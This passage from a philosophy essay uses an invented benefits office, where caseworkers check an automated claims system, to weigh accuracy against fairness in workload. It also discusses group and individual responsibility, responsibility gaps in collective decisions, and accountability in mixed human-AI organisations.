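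The claimants have far more at stake. If the office removed its caseworkers from the process, 20 errors a week would reach claimants instead of 6.5. Mainz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people and machines are equally accurate. They accept that other reasons may outweigh theirs, and that professionals might object if work they value were taken away to protect their well-being. Ben could reasonably prefer to keep his job and risk making mistakes in it.

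Their argument is more convincing where a supervisor adds nothing. If the dairy operator should always press the button, the dairy would lose little by letting the system start the flushing itself, and this would spare him the blame. Similarly, the benefits office could stop asking Ben to sign fraud scores he cannot check. If the law requires a person to oversee the scores, the office has to show Ben the evidence behind each one before he signs it, so that he can check it.

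## When the best result and a fair distribution conflict

When Ana checks random files for 40 hours a week, the office catches 14.4 errors a week instead of the 13.5 it catches under the equal split, but she checks for 20 hours more than each of her colleagues. All four work a 40-hour week, so Ana has no time left for interviews and appeals, while Ben, Chloe and Dev each have five more hours for them than under the equal split. The manager needs some way to weigh the extra errors caught against this inequality.

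### Three ways to weigh results against fairness

The manager could give one standard priority and use the other only to break ties. If results come first, Ana checks for 40 hours, even if that catches only one more error a year. If fairness comes first and means equal hours, everyone checks for 25, even if one extra hour from Ana would catch five more errors a week. Neither policy seems sensible. Putting fairness first also requires the manager to choose what counts as fair, because equal duties, equal gains and need each support a different rota.

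Alternatively, she could set a limit for fairness and get the best results she can within it. If she decides that nobody should have to check for more than 30 hours, Ana works 30 hours and her colleagues work 23 hours and 20 minutes each. The office then catches 13.8 errors, achieving a third of the possible gain. Ana can refuse a 31st hour without arguing about how many errors it would catch. Persson and Hedlund have a similar worry about the people best able to guide the development of AI. They partly accept that anyone who can help with such an important task ought to do so, but they would balance its importance against the burden on the individual, so that the most able people don't take on an unreasonably large share.

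A limit of 30 hours, rather than 28 or 34, is hard to justify. Keeping strictly to the limit would also be a mistake in an emergency. If a faulty update caused the system to make errors on 200 claims in one week, Ana should probably work past her limit and get the time back later.

The manager could instead put a price on inequality, measured in errors. The simplest measure of inequality is the gap between Ana's hours and a colleague's. Widening the gap by one hour moves 45 minutes of checking to Ana, 15 from each colleague. Ana catches 0.18 errors in an hour of checking and a colleague catches 0.12, so the office gains

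0.75 × (0.18 − 0.12) = 0.045 errors.

The manager should choose the equal split if she thinks an hour of inequality is worse than 0.045 missed errors, or about one missed error per 22 hours. If she thinks it is less bad than that, she should give Ana all 40 hours.

A fixed penalty for each hour of gap never leads to a rota in between, which is odd, because a gap of twenty hours matters far more than a gap of two. The penalty could instead rise as the gap widens. If the penalty for an extra hour is 0.0045 errors times the size of the gap, it reaches 0.045 errors when the gap is ten hours. Ana should then check for 32.5 hours and each of her colleagues for 22.5, and the office catches about 13.95 errors.

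Nobody knows how many hours of inequality are worth accepting to catch one error, but trying to decide makes the manager think about what the errors are. Twenty-two hours is a lot if most of them cost a claimant a few pounds until the following month, but not much if they stop people paying their rent. The danger of trading is that enough small gains to claimants could outweigh any burden on Ana, however heavy. Trading within a limit avoids this and is probably the most defensible of these policies.

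### Whether claimants should come first

A claimant might say that fairness among colleagues shouldn't count at all when her money is at stake. She cannot take her claim to another office, she may never learn that the decision was wrong, and she could lose her home. The caseworkers chose the job and are paid for it. A hospital would be failing some of its patients if it gave them a worse surgeon to keep all its surgeons' operating lists equally long. The office exists to pay people what they are owed, and on this view it should treat its staff fairly only in ways that don't make it worse at that.

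This argument leads to a conclusion that few people accept. If claimants' interest in correct decisions always came first, the office would owe them a second reader for every file, and perhaps a third. Claimants are owed a competent, careful check and a way to appeal, but nobody has promised them the highest accuracy the office could achieve.

The argument also leaves out whoever sets the budget. The office could catch 0.9 more errors by paying for 20 more hours of checking a week, or half a full-time post. This estimate uses the rate calculated earlier for second readings, which assumes that readers don't become less careful or miss the same errors. If the manager tells Ana that claimants need her extra hours, she can reply that funding half a post would also meet that need, but the office would rather use her hours.

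Comparing what each person stands to lose gives different answers depending on whether we compare people's prospects beforehand or what happens to them in the end, and philosophers disagree about which to compare. If Ana takes the heavier load, a claimant's chance of an uncaught error falls from 0.65% to 0.56%, while Ana is certain to lose 15 hours of more interesting work every week. Judged beforehand, she seems to have the larger complaint. But under the equal split about 47 more people a year get the wrong amount, and some of them lose far more than Ana would. Where errors can make people lose their homes, it is hard to tell them that their chances were good, so claimants should come first. Ana's complaint is stronger where errors are small and soon corrected.

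Persson and Hedlund argue that a distribution people see as grossly unfair will not work in practice. If they are right, even a manager who cared only about claimants would have to consider how Ana sees her rota. They also think the distribution must be justifiable to the people affected, especially those who carry more, and that this probably means drawing on several principles at once.

They offer no evidence for this prediction, but it could easily come true in a small office. Suppose Ana checks for 40 hours a week for a year, leaves because of it, and is replaced by someone who catches 60% of errors. During that year, the office caught 47 more errors than it would have with an equal split. It now catches 12 a week, 1.5 fewer than if she had stayed on equal hours, so it loses the whole gain in about seven months. The prediction is less plausible for milder unfairness, since people put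 up with a good deal of it at work. Three extra hours of checking probably wouldn't make Ana leave.

### Tasks that nobody owns

A rota can divide the files well and still leave other tasks undone. In *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (2011), a thesis about engineering research teams, Neelke Doorn calls a distribution of responsibilities complete if every relevant moral issue has someone responsible for addressing it. That person doesn't have to prevent every risk but should consider whatever could reasonably be known.

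Doorn describes two ways a distribution of responsibility can be incomplete. The first is that nobody raises an issue. For example, nobody in the benefits office may have thought to ask whether the system treats people with irregular wages worse than others. The second is that everyone agrees somebody should deal with an issue, but expects a colleague to do it. Ben, Chloe and Dev may all have seen wages counted twice, and each may assume that one of the others has told the supplier.

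The 3TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, the Dutch centre where Doorn worked, treats the problem of many hands as a tension between completeness and fairness. Completeness is less demanding than the best result. The benefits office achieves completeness because every file has a reader, but 6.5 errors a week still get through.

Completeness conflicts with fairness when a task needs an owner but nobody can fairly be given it. In Doorn's example, the public wants somebody to look after every risk of a new technology, so it may seem useful to make everyone who works on it responsible for preventing harm. Some researchers may think it unfair to have to look after risks that are very unlikely or that they know little about, and would leave those to a specialist. The benefits office has the same difficulty with the fraud scores that Ben cannot check. Making him sign them would give the task an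 owner, but it would be unfair to him.

People differ in which requirement they notice. In an earlier session that Doorn ran on an invented case of industrial pollution, two of the eight participants started with the tasks and looked for someone to do each. Most of the others started with the people and asked what each could fairly be expected to do. An office that consults only one of these groups may leave a gap in its rota or overload a colleague.

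A simple table can prevent the gaps. *Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice* lists 22 tasks related to algorithmic fairness in a health project, with exactly one role accountable for each. Other roles could carry out the work, give advice or receive information. Contributors recorded disagreement or uncertainty instead of forcing an answer, and the researchers took whatever was still unclear to the project's leaders. A table like this gives every task an owner, but it doesn't ensure that responsibility is shared fairly, since the same role could be accountable for all 22.

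### A procedure for reaching agreement

Caseworkers who disagree about what fairness means might still agree on a rota. *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks* (Doorn, 2010) uses two ideas from the political philosopher John Rawls to develop a procedure based on this possibility.

One idea is wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her moral principles and broader moral outlook, and revises any of them until they fit together. Ana might think that 40 hours of checking is unfair, but also that the best surgeon should do the hardest operations. She would then have to change one of these views or explain why the two cases differ. The other idea is overlapping consensus, an arrangement that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons. It has to be more than a bargain, so if Ben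 agreed to sign the fraud scores only because the manager controls his holidays, his agreement would not make the arrangement fair.

Doorn also rejects simple majority voting, because it can be unfair to people with minority views. In the benefits office, Ana's three colleagues could vote to give her the 40 hours every year. Under Doorn's procedure, everyone with a reasonable stake must take part or have their interests represented, and participants must feel free to raise unwelcome arguments. They must also come to see other people's views as legitimate, though they need not adopt them.

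She tried the procedure on a real project developing a network of sensors to monitor patients with a chronic lung disease at home. She interviewed 13 people from the partner organisations and listed eight moral tasks based on their answers. These included deciding how secure the system had to be, settling who could see the data, and keeping track of risks.

Eight people working on the project then attended a workshop. Each assigned the tasks to parts of the project, such as software research, clinical experiments or project management, or placed them outside the project. Doorn asked about parts of the project rather than named people to keep participants from accusing colleagues of neglect. The participants discussed their disagreements and the conditions for being responsible, then assigned the tasks again. They did all this anonymously on laptops, so that a doctoral student could contradict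 a senior engineer.

In the first round, participants spread the tasks across the project. In the second, they gave more of them to the project management and the clinical partner, and left few outside the project. Some considered what a fair workload would be, while others considered who was best equipped for a task or how to involve the patients. Participants sometimes assigned the tasks the same way despite having different concerns, or disagreed despite sharing one. Some senior participants worried about the load on the doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Soon afterwards, the project held a meeting to discuss the clinical experiments in more detail.

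This suggests that Ana and Ben at the benefits office could accept the same rota even if she cares most about workload and he cares most about errors. But Doorn acknowledges the limits of her small test. The participants didn't agree on everything, and they interpreted the outcome differently. Some thought the ethics of the project was a joint effort, while others thought coordinating it was mainly a job for the clinical partner or the management. With only one project, she could not tell whether her procedure had brought people closer or whether any well-run workshop would have done so. Having an ethicist at project meetings had probably also made the researchers more attentive to moral issues.

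The participants may also have found it easy to agree that the clinical side should do more, since all eight had a background in engineering, only one came from the rehabilitation research centre, and no patients took part. Doorn argues that their agreement was genuine and not the result of group pressure, because the assignments were anonymous. Anonymity does make pressure less likely, but a group can still give work to people who are barely represented in it.

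The benefits office would have to adapt the procedure. Proposals would not be very anonymous among four people, because the hours proposed for each person would hint at who wrote them. For example, a proposal that gives Ana 40 hours probably didn't come from Ana. Somebody would also have to speak for the claimants. Caseworkers dividing hours among themselves by name would probably cause more friction than assigning tasks to parts of a project. Still, holding two rounds with a discussion between them would take very little effort, and the manager would learn which disagreements were about the facts and which were about fairness.

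### Making the conflict smaller

The office can also change the facts that cause the conflict. If training raised Ben, Chloe and Dev from 60% to 70%, the equal split would catch 15 errors a week, more than the 14.4 it now catches with Ana on 40 hours. If the training took each of them away from checking for 20 hours, the office would miss about 7 errors that it would otherwise have caught, and would make up for them in five weeks.

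An improvement of ten percentage points is plausible, since training about automation bias raised the share of wrong instructions that people rejected by more than that in Skitka's flight simulation. But the training didn't help them notice unannounced events, so a course might help Ben resist a bad recommendation without helping him notice a problem that the system has missed.

Training doesn't remove the conflict, because Ana would still be better than her colleagues. After training, the office would catch 15.6 errors with her on 40 hours, and the gain from the unequal rota would shrink from 0.9 errors to 0.6.

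Changing which files Ana reads helps more than giving her more hours. If she reads the claims with irregular wages, which contain 16 of the 20 errors, another 15 hours adds very little because the remaining files contain only four errors.

| What the office does | Errors caught with equal hours | Errors caught with Ana on 40 hours | Gain from the unequal rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
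| Trains the other three to 70% | 15.0 | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| Gives Ana the irregular-wage claims | 16.8 | 17.04 | 0.24 |
| Does both | 17.2 | 17.36 | 0.16 |

If the office does both, it catches only 0.008 more errors for each hour of difference in workload, and it would be hard to justify giving Ana a load 20 hours heavier for that. Her share can still be unfair because of how her work is judged. She misses 1.6 errors a week in the irregular-wage claims, compared with 0.5 in the same number of random files, because those claims contain more errors. A manager who counted misses without allowing for this would blame Ana for having the hardest files.

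### Pay, rotation and fixed terms

The office could compensate Ana for any inequality that remains. Persson and Hedlund mention the view that people who take on responsibility deserve compensation, but they don't pursue it. If the office kept the original unequal rota and paid Ana an extra £4 for each of her 15 additional hours, it would spend £60 a week to catch 0.9 more errors. That is about £67 per error, which is cheap if a typical error costs a family its rent.

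If Ana can refuse the offer without penalty, her acceptance is good evidence that the arrangement is fair to her, though weaker evidence if she badly needs the money. Pay also does not give her the practice with appeals that she may need for promotion, so some protected time for appeals might be worth more to her than the £60.

Paying Ana would give her a reason to keep quiet if her accuracy fell late in the week, and the manager might stop training the others once she had found somebody willing to do the work. Johann Laux, who writes on the governance of AI, recommends designing human oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He calls this institutionalising distrust, and takes the idea from democratic theory, in which people have good reason to trust a government because its rules don't rely on officials being good. He proposes six principles: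 justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. They are meant to make oversight trustworthy to the public, especially in public institutions, so using them to judge whether a rota is fair to the supervisors goes beyond their original purpose.

Justification, in Laux's sense, includes testing whether the oversight works. Before renewing Ana's extra pay, the benefits office should therefore measure her catch rate late in the week. Limiting the competence of institutions means dividing power among them so that none has too much. In a small office, that would be a reason for someone other than the manager to measure the catch rate, since the manager benefits from finding that all is well. Accountability requires a way to challenge decisions, and if the office extends this to its staff, Ana needs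 someone other than the manager to hear a complaint about her hours.

Rotating the heavy load shares it equally but gives up the whole benefit of an unequal split. If each caseworker takes a turn at 40 hours for three months while the others work 20, the office catches 14.4 errors a week in Ana's quarter and 13.2 in each of the other three. The average is 13.5, the same as when everybody works 25 hours all year.

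Rotation makes more sense for the audit. Laux recommends periodical mandates for people who review a system's decisions afterwards, but not for those who help to make them. His main concern is outside auditors, who might go easy on a client to be hired again. Dev is on a salary, so that temptation is weaker, but after three years of audits he might be reluctant to report a fault he should have found in the first one. Laux warns that rotation can prevent auditors from gaining experience, and suggests combining it with a minimum standard of competence. Dev could hand over to Chloe once she has worked alongside him for a few months.

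A fixed term for Ana's heavier load works well if the office uses the time to train her colleagues. Suppose she checks for 40 hours a week for six months. Ben, Chloe and Dev check for 20 hours each, which leaves them time for training, and they reach a 70% catch rate by the end. For the next six months, Ana checks for 10 hours a week and the others for 30 each. The office catches 14.4 errors a week in both halves of the year, and everyone averages 25 hours. If all four checked for 25 hours a week throughout, with the same training, the office would catch 13.5 errors a week in the first half and 15 in the second, an average of 14.25. It does slightly better by relying on Ana while her advantage is largest and giving her a lighter load when it is smaller. She has to trust the manager to reduce her hours later, so the office should put the end date in writing before she starts.

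Laux points out that groups can reduce the influence of one person's bad motives, and that they need at least three members to gain much by pooling their judgements. But a group of four caseworkers deciding on the rota by majority vote could still exploit Ana. He also thinks the results of testing human overseers should be public, particularly in the public sector. If the office published each caseworker's catch rate, claimants would learn how reliable its checks were, but a claimant whose file went to Ben could reasonably ask why it hadn't gone to Ana. The office could instead publish its overall rate and give each caseworker their own figure privately, so that the public would know how well the checking works and Ben wouldn't face complaints about a rota he didn't choose.

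## Whether the organisation itself can be responsible

The claimant whose wages the system counted twice has never heard of Ben. Her refusal letter came from the benefits office, and when she says that "they" got it wrong, she means the office, which may be shorthand for the people who work there. But some philosophers think an organisation can literally do wrong, so blaming the office is different from blaming Ben, the manager or all the staff together.

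### What a group agent is

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, gives Boeing, the British state and the National Health Service (NHS) as examples of group agents, which can form judgements and aims as a unit and act on them. The NHS gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Medical staff, managers and politicians all made mistakes, but many of them contributed little, worked under pressure or only partly understood the situation. Storrs-Fox suggests that each person's share of the blame might be very small, and that only the group is fully to blame for harm on that scale.

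Most collections of people are not group agents. Strangers on a pedestrian crossing have no joint aim. Two people who rob a bank together do have one, but the pair is not a further agent that can be blamed alongside them. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who set out an influential theory of group agents in 2011, argue that a group can be responsible only if it has a procedure for reaching judgements and keeps those judgements consistent over time. The group must also face a morally significant choice, understand the options well enough to judge them, and control which one it takes.

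The benefits office probably qualifies. It decides whom to pay, it can learn from its staff that a decision was unjust, and it can change the system or stop using it. The four caseworkers probably do not qualify as a group if they follow the manager's rota and never decide anything together.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a group can itself be responsible. In 1948 H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous", because he thought that only individuals could be guilty and that nobody should take the blame for other people's conduct. R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that groups have no moral faults because they make no moral choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) also describes several replies. Deborah Tollefsen argues that anger at a group is not simply anger at its members. David Cooper points out that a club or a nation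 can survive a complete change of members, so a statement about it does not reduce to statements about particular people.

Cooper accepts that our habit of blaming groups could be mistaken. But his point about membership matters to the claimant, because she can still expect the office to pay what it owes her if Ben and the manager both leave, just as a company keeps its debts when its directors change. It is harder to show that the office also deserves her resentment. Defenders of group responsibility rely mainly on decisions that no individual seems to have made to show this.

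### A verdict that most of the panel would reject

Suppose the office sends disputed refusals to a panel of Ben, Chloe and Dev. A refusal should stand only if the data behind it are sound and the system applied the rule correctly. The reviewers disagree about one case:

| | Are the data sound? | Was the rule applied correctly? | Should the refusal stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
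| Chloe | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel upholds the refusal if it votes on the two questions and draws the conclusion that follows, but overturns it by two votes to one if it votes directly on the refusal. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Suppose the reviewers must also answer a third question, whether the claimant had a chance to send missing documents, and a refusal should stand only if all three answers are yes. If each reviewer answers no to a different question, every question still gets two yes votes, so the panel upholds a refusal that all three reviewers think is wrong. Pettit argues that we cannot hold any of them individually responsible for a verdict they unanimously opposed. The panel seems to have a judgement that none of its members shares, and defenders of group responsibility conclude that the panel itself must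 be held responsible for it.

The example shows that a group's verdict can differ from its members' verdicts, but it is less convincing as evidence that no individual is responsible. The panel's verdict depends entirely on the reviewers' answers and the rule for combining them, and somebody chose that rule. Reviewers who see the result and sign a letter they all believe to be wrong are also at fault, whatever the rule.

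A manager could work out the consequences of each rule beforehand. Suppose each reviewer answers each of the original two questions correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the data are unsound but the system applied the rule correctly, a panel that votes on each question will wrongly uphold the refusal 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for a panel that votes on the result. If the refusal is right, voting on each question upholds it 80% of the time, and voting on the result only 70%. Voting on the result lets fewer wrong refusals through but overturns more correct ones. A manager who chose between the rules without considering this difference would be open to criticism herself.

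### When no single vote would have changed the result

Suppose instead that the panel takes one secret vote, and all three reviewers uphold a wrong refusal. Chloe can say that her vote made no difference, because the refusal would have stood by two votes to one if she had opposed it. Ben and Dev can say the same. If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, none of the three seems responsible, which leaves only the panel to blame.

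In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) express this test mathematically. They draw a decision as a tree, with branches for the participants' possible actions. They then work back from the ends of the branches, marking each point where a given person could force a given result, whatever the others did. A person is responsible for an outcome if she could have forced a different one at some point on the way to it. In a secret majority vote among three people, nobody is individually responsible, even when the vote is two to one, because no voter can force a result without knowing how the others will vote.

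This test excuses too much. Chloe's and Dev's votes were together enough to uphold the refusal, but neither was enough alone, so each was a necessary part of a sufficient set. Porter and colleagues use that as their test of causal responsibility, and all three reviewers meet it. If none of them opened the file, Chloe cannot excuse herself by saying that two colleagues were just as careless. The voting argument is therefore a weak reason to blame the panel instead of its members, but it gives each reviewer a tempting excuse, which the office can remove by changing the procedure.

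*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) is about designing group decisions so that individuals remain accountable. In the paper, a person also counts as responsible if her action made the outcome unavoidable, whatever the others did. In one example, three factories hold 20, 10 and 10 kilograms of a pollutant, and the fish in a river die if 15 kilograms enter it at once. Suppose the factories decide simultaneously and the two smaller ones dump their waste. Neither could have guaranteed the fish's survival, because the other two factories held enough to kill them, and neither made the fish's death certain by itself. So nobody is responsible on either test.

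Naumov shows that making people act in turn can close such gaps. If the three reviewers vote aloud, one after another, whoever casts the second vote for a wrong refusal decides the outcome and is responsible for it. But this divides blame poorly. If Ben and Chloe both approve the refusal without reading the file, only Chloe is responsible, because she voted second, and Ben is never responsible because he always votes first. Naumov recognises that a fixed order can leave some participants with no responsibility, and suggests that a good procedure might give everyone some.

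Giving each reviewer a veto does this better. Naumov describes the launch procedure for American nuclear missiles, in which the president must authorise the launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. Each of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one happens. The office could likewise let a refusal stand only if every reviewer agrees. This is the one-objection rule that makes redundant checking catch more errors, and under it nobody who approved a wrong refusal can say that her vote made no difference.

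The panel can also make the opposite mistake and overturn a correct refusal. No reviewer could have guaranteed that the refusal would stand, so nobody is responsible on the test in Naumov and Tao's paper on gaps. Naumov and Tao find the same gap when the missiles should have been launched but stay in their silos. The gap is not very worrying in the office, because a reviewer who uses her veto ensures that the refusal is overturned, so she is responsible on Naumov's additional test.

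Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure leaves no gaps, on their original test, if and only if every route through it includes a point where one person could have settled the matter either way. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. Their example is a dean who can take an unpopular decision herself or pass it to a committee of three. The committee members are never individually responsible for its majority decisions, but the dean always is, because she could have decided alone. Likewise, if the manager of the benefits office had the power to decide disputed refusals herself, setting up a panel would not free her from responsibility for its decisions.

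Another drawback of the veto is that several people are responsible at once and may blame each other. Naumov and Tao (2025) illustrate this in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* with a bill that dies because the US president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible. The paper concerns procedures in which people act in turn and know what the others have done. With two people, the only way to avoid shared responsibility is to let one of them decide alone. With more than two, avoiding it requires a procedure that at some point hands the whole decision to one person.

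An office should probably accept the shared responsibility. Having a single decider would make it easy to identify who was responsible, but the office would lose whatever a second reader adds. Recording each reviewer's vote and reasons separately can make it harder for reviewers to blame each other, much as individual feedback discouraged loafing in the Berlin experiments.

Clear individual responsibility can also be unfair. Naumov discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. In his model, the autopilot hands control to the human driver shortly before a collision, so that both could have prevented it. He suggests letting the driver alone decide when to take over, which would make her solely responsible. If she could not tell in time that she needed to take over, she would be in Elish's moral crumple zone. Naumov accepts that people are responsible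 only if they know which action would prevent the harm. But he also suggests that a designer could relieve some participants of responsibility by keeping information from them. The office could do that by hiding the payslips from Ben. This would make it clearer whom to blame, but the claimant would lose one of her safeguards.

### Responsibility that belongs only to the group

Another argument for group responsibility comes from the ethics of autonomous military systems, such as spy drones that choose where to look and software that suggests targets. Its premise is that conduct is under control when it comes from a process that recognises reasons, including moral ones, and adjusts to them. That process might be spread across several people. Suppose ten children are drowning and three men are on the shore. Each man can save one child by swimming, but together they can push out a heavy raft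 and save all ten. Only the men as a group control whether all ten survive.

Something similar could happen with complaints in the benefits office. Suppose ten claimants report that the system has counted their wages twice, and each of the four caseworkers handles two or three of the reports. Each corrects the decisions and reasonably treats the mistakes as accidents. The office as a whole has received enough reports to reveal a pattern, but no individual in it has. If the office could have put the reports together but didn't, a defender of purely collective responsibility could say that the office is to blame for the next mistaken refusal and that none of the caseworkers is.

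Blaming the office still affects the people in it. Defenders distinguish blame and penalties, which fall on the group, from the burdens they create for individuals. If a court fines the office £20,000 and the office cancels a training course to pay, Chloe bears a burden, but the court has not punished her. Defenders compare this with imprisoning a murderer whose family depends on his wages. The family suffers, but few people would see this as a reason to stop punishing murderers.

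The comparison works for the fine but less well for blame. Nobody resents the murderer's family for the murder, but in a military example used to defend group responsibility, protesters shout at members of a unit whose missiles killed civilians. If claimants shouted at Chloe on her way into the office, it would not help her much to know they were blaming her only as a member of the organisation.

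Defenders try to protect innocent people by counting as members only those who take part in the relevant decisions or fail to object when they could. This leaves out a cleaner or a clerk who knew nothing. But it includes someone who voted against the decision and lost, unless she leaves the group, and even someone who stays because she needs the wages to feed her children. That would be hard to justify to Chloe under a fairness standard. The limit on membership is sensible, but it makes group blame fairer mainly by making it more like individual blame.

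How far the argument applies to offices depends on their structure. Armies have a chain of command, so it is fairly easy to tell who belongs to the group that made a decision. The benefits office also has a hierarchy, so the argument applies to it reasonably well. It does not apply to the office and its software supplier together, because they share no procedure for making decisions. If the fault arose because the supplier misunderstood what the office wanted, there may be no single group to blame.

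Collective responsibility could therefore fill fewer gaps than it appears to. Sometimes no group meets the conditions for responsibility. Even when one does, blaming it may not give people what they wanted from a responsible individual. The claimant might want somebody to feel remorse, for instance, and the office cannot feel remorse unless someone in it does.

In a reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor's work on collective responsibility and AI, Wood (2024) argues that one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for deciding to deploy a weapon and for what follows, however autonomous the weapon is. A commander who released dogs trained to kill, with no way to supervise them, would be responsible if they attacked civilians. Similarly, a manager who let the benefits system send out refusals with nobody checking them could not blame the software.

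Wood's point is weaker when the manager deployed the system carefully. A commander who deploys a weapon expects it to kill people, whereas the manager may have bought a well-tested system and had no reason to expect it to count wages twice. She is responsible for buying it, but that does not mean she deserves blame for every error it makes. A committee may also have chosen the system, in which case the problem of many hands applies to that choice too.

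Wood (2025) argues that limits set before deployment can keep responsibility clear even for weapons that select and engage targets without human input at the time. The same idea works well in an office, where the manager could let the system decide claims with one steady wage and require a caseworker to decide the rest. If the system then refused somebody with irregular wages without a caseworker, the office could ask who had set the limit and who had failed to apply it.

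### The case for blaming only individuals

Individualists deny that we need group responsibility. They agree that it can be hard to find the person at fault in an organisation, and they have a good explanation. Staff follow policies that other people wrote, and each sees only part of a decision. Some actions need several people to cooperate, and one decision can apply to thousands of cases.

Suppose a car company asks three engineers to review a cheaper ignition switch. One thinks it is unsafe, another thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer is confident it is safe. Under company policy, they vote and the senior engineer writes a single report. An executive relies on the report to reassure the board, which approves the switch by nine votes to one and later triples production. Six drivers die, although nobody knowingly chose to sell that many dangerous cars.

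Individualists reply that belonging to an organisation raises the standard of care. People who are unusually able to cause or prevent harm must take more care than others. A person with a dangerous infection must take extra precautions, and a dermatologist who notices a deadly growth on a stranger's skin may have a duty to mention it. An organisation gives its members both kinds of power. Someone filling in her own benefits form might reasonably ignore a one in 1,000 chance of a particular mistake. The office handles 52,000 claims a year, so a fault with the same probability would affect about 52 people a year, and whoever configures the system ought to look for it.

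Those with enough knowledge and authority also have a duty to look after how the organisation works. Individualists compare them with parents, who must keep a child's behaviour within moral limits until the child can do this alone. In the car company, the senior engineer should have reconsidered his view when his colleagues had doubts, and they should have pressed those doubts outside the official process. Whoever set up a safety review with three people, one report and no room for dissent is to blame, and so are executives who knew about the review's defects and didn't fix them.

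The same reasoning applies to the ten complaints about double-counted wages. The caseworkers may have done nothing wrong, but the manager could have kept a shared list of the system's mistakes. If she knew that reports went to four different people and never arranged for anyone to compare the reports, she is largely responsible for the office's failure. The fault happened months before the refusal, so it is easy to miss if we look only at the people who handled the file.

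Individualists also argue that group blame does harm. Pressure on an organisation to improve works only if particular people feel it, because somebody has to propose the new policy or call the vote. If everybody blames the organisation, each person can wait for someone else to act, and a manager who ignored warnings can use the organisation's apology to avoid blame.

Blaming a group tends to implicate people who did nothing wrong. Imagine that the engineer who thought the switch unsafe had warned her superiors repeatedly, written to the board and published her concerns, and that the company had demoted her for it. If the company's guilt were shared among its members, she would bear some of it. Defenders of group blame could say that members deserve only a mild form of blame, which doesn't justify hostility towards them personally. Individualists reply that blame mild enough to be fair to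 the engineer would not make anybody change.

This objection is strong against dividing a group's guilt among its members by default, but weaker against blaming the group and leaving the innocent members alone. Pressure on an organisation can also achieve more than the objection implies. A new manager who had no part in the old decisions cannot be guilty of them, but public anger at the office gives her a reason to fix the system quickly.

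*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses a ferry disaster that is a harder case for individualists. The official inquiry found that the ferry company had poor routines for checking and management, but the courts did not identify anyone, in the company or on the ship, who was enough at fault to justify a penalty that seemed to match the disaster. An individualist can reply that poor routines are the fault of managers, and that managers with hundreds of lives in their care should meet a very high standard. That may well be right about the ferry. But in other cases several people could each make a small, understandable mistake, and no standard of care would make any one of those mistakes a fault as large as the harm.

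Individualists then have to say that nobody is fully to blame. They can still hold that the organisation should pay compensation and change its routines, because they distinguish moral blame from legal liability and from a duty to put things right. Both sides can therefore agree that the benefits office must repay the claimant, correct the system and apologise. They still disagree about whether she could be right to resent the office when nobody in it deserves resentment.

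### Groups that include AI systems

All these accounts assume that an organisation's members are people. Storrs-Fox expects organisations to give AI agents jobs that engineers, managers and inspectors once did, and asks whether such mixed groups could still be culpable. He worries that they might not be, because culpability requires some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties a carpet lacks this grasp, and many philosophers think current AI systems do too. Boeing has it through its human members, who can recognise that cutting corners is wrong and can hire more experienced inspectors.

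A mixed group can keep this moral understanding as long as some people remain in it. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could have applied that understanding to the action. On this view, people must play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. The office plausibly meets this condition if Ben reviews a refusal and has the power to stop it. It may not meet the condition if the system sends the letter by itself while Ben is working on appeals.

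This has the awkward consequence that the office might reduce its culpability for wrong refusals by taking its caseworkers out of the process. The obvious answer is that people decided to remove them, and the office can be culpable for that decision. Storrs-Fox also thinks there will often be reason to require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups, so that a group can answer for what they do. He doesn't say in detail which roles the people must have.

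Storrs-Fox argues that an organisation's human members may not form a group of their own that could be blamed instead of the whole organisation. The left-handed employees of a company have no aims or decisions in common apart from the company's, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI agents would not give them any. In the benefits office, however, the caseworkers and their manager could meet, decide and act without the system, so they might well be a group agent.

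Other philosophers disagree about what an AI system would have to be like to share responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports List's view that it may be plausible to treat some AI systems much as we treat group agents, with a form of moral and legal responsibility. If a company can be responsible because of how it forms judgements and acts on them, it is hard to see why a machine with the same abilities could not be. *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* gives a reason for treating machines and groups differently. On this view, designers determine the beliefs and desires behind a machine's choices, so the machine resembles a secretly manipulated person. The paper exempts groups from this comparison because they depend on human persons.

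The benefits system would not be responsible on either view. It compares wages with entitlement rules and cannot judge whether a refusal is unjust. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gaps of AI reduce to a choice between two familiar problems: tracing the harm to many individuals, or accepting that collectives can be responsible. That fits the office, where the system is not itself responsible but adds to the number of people who contribute to a decision, including engineers the manager has never met.

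Automation may change what the office can do for the claimant more than it changes whom she can blame. *Find the Gap* warns that the members of a well-meaning but heavily automated organisation may be as powerless as an airline agent to respond properly to someone the organisation has harmed. If the claimant calls and Ben can only read the system's decision back to her, the office may be willing to answer for its mistake but have nobody able to do so. It needs at least one person who can open her file, see that the September wages appear twice and change the decision.

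## What a shared duty requires of each member

The benefits office can check a claim only if somebody who works there reads the file. The office as a whole may owe the claimant a correct decision, but that doesn't settle what Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev must each do. They could share the duty in at least four ways, which differ in who has failed when an error gets through and who must step in when a colleague stops checking.

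### Four ways to share a duty

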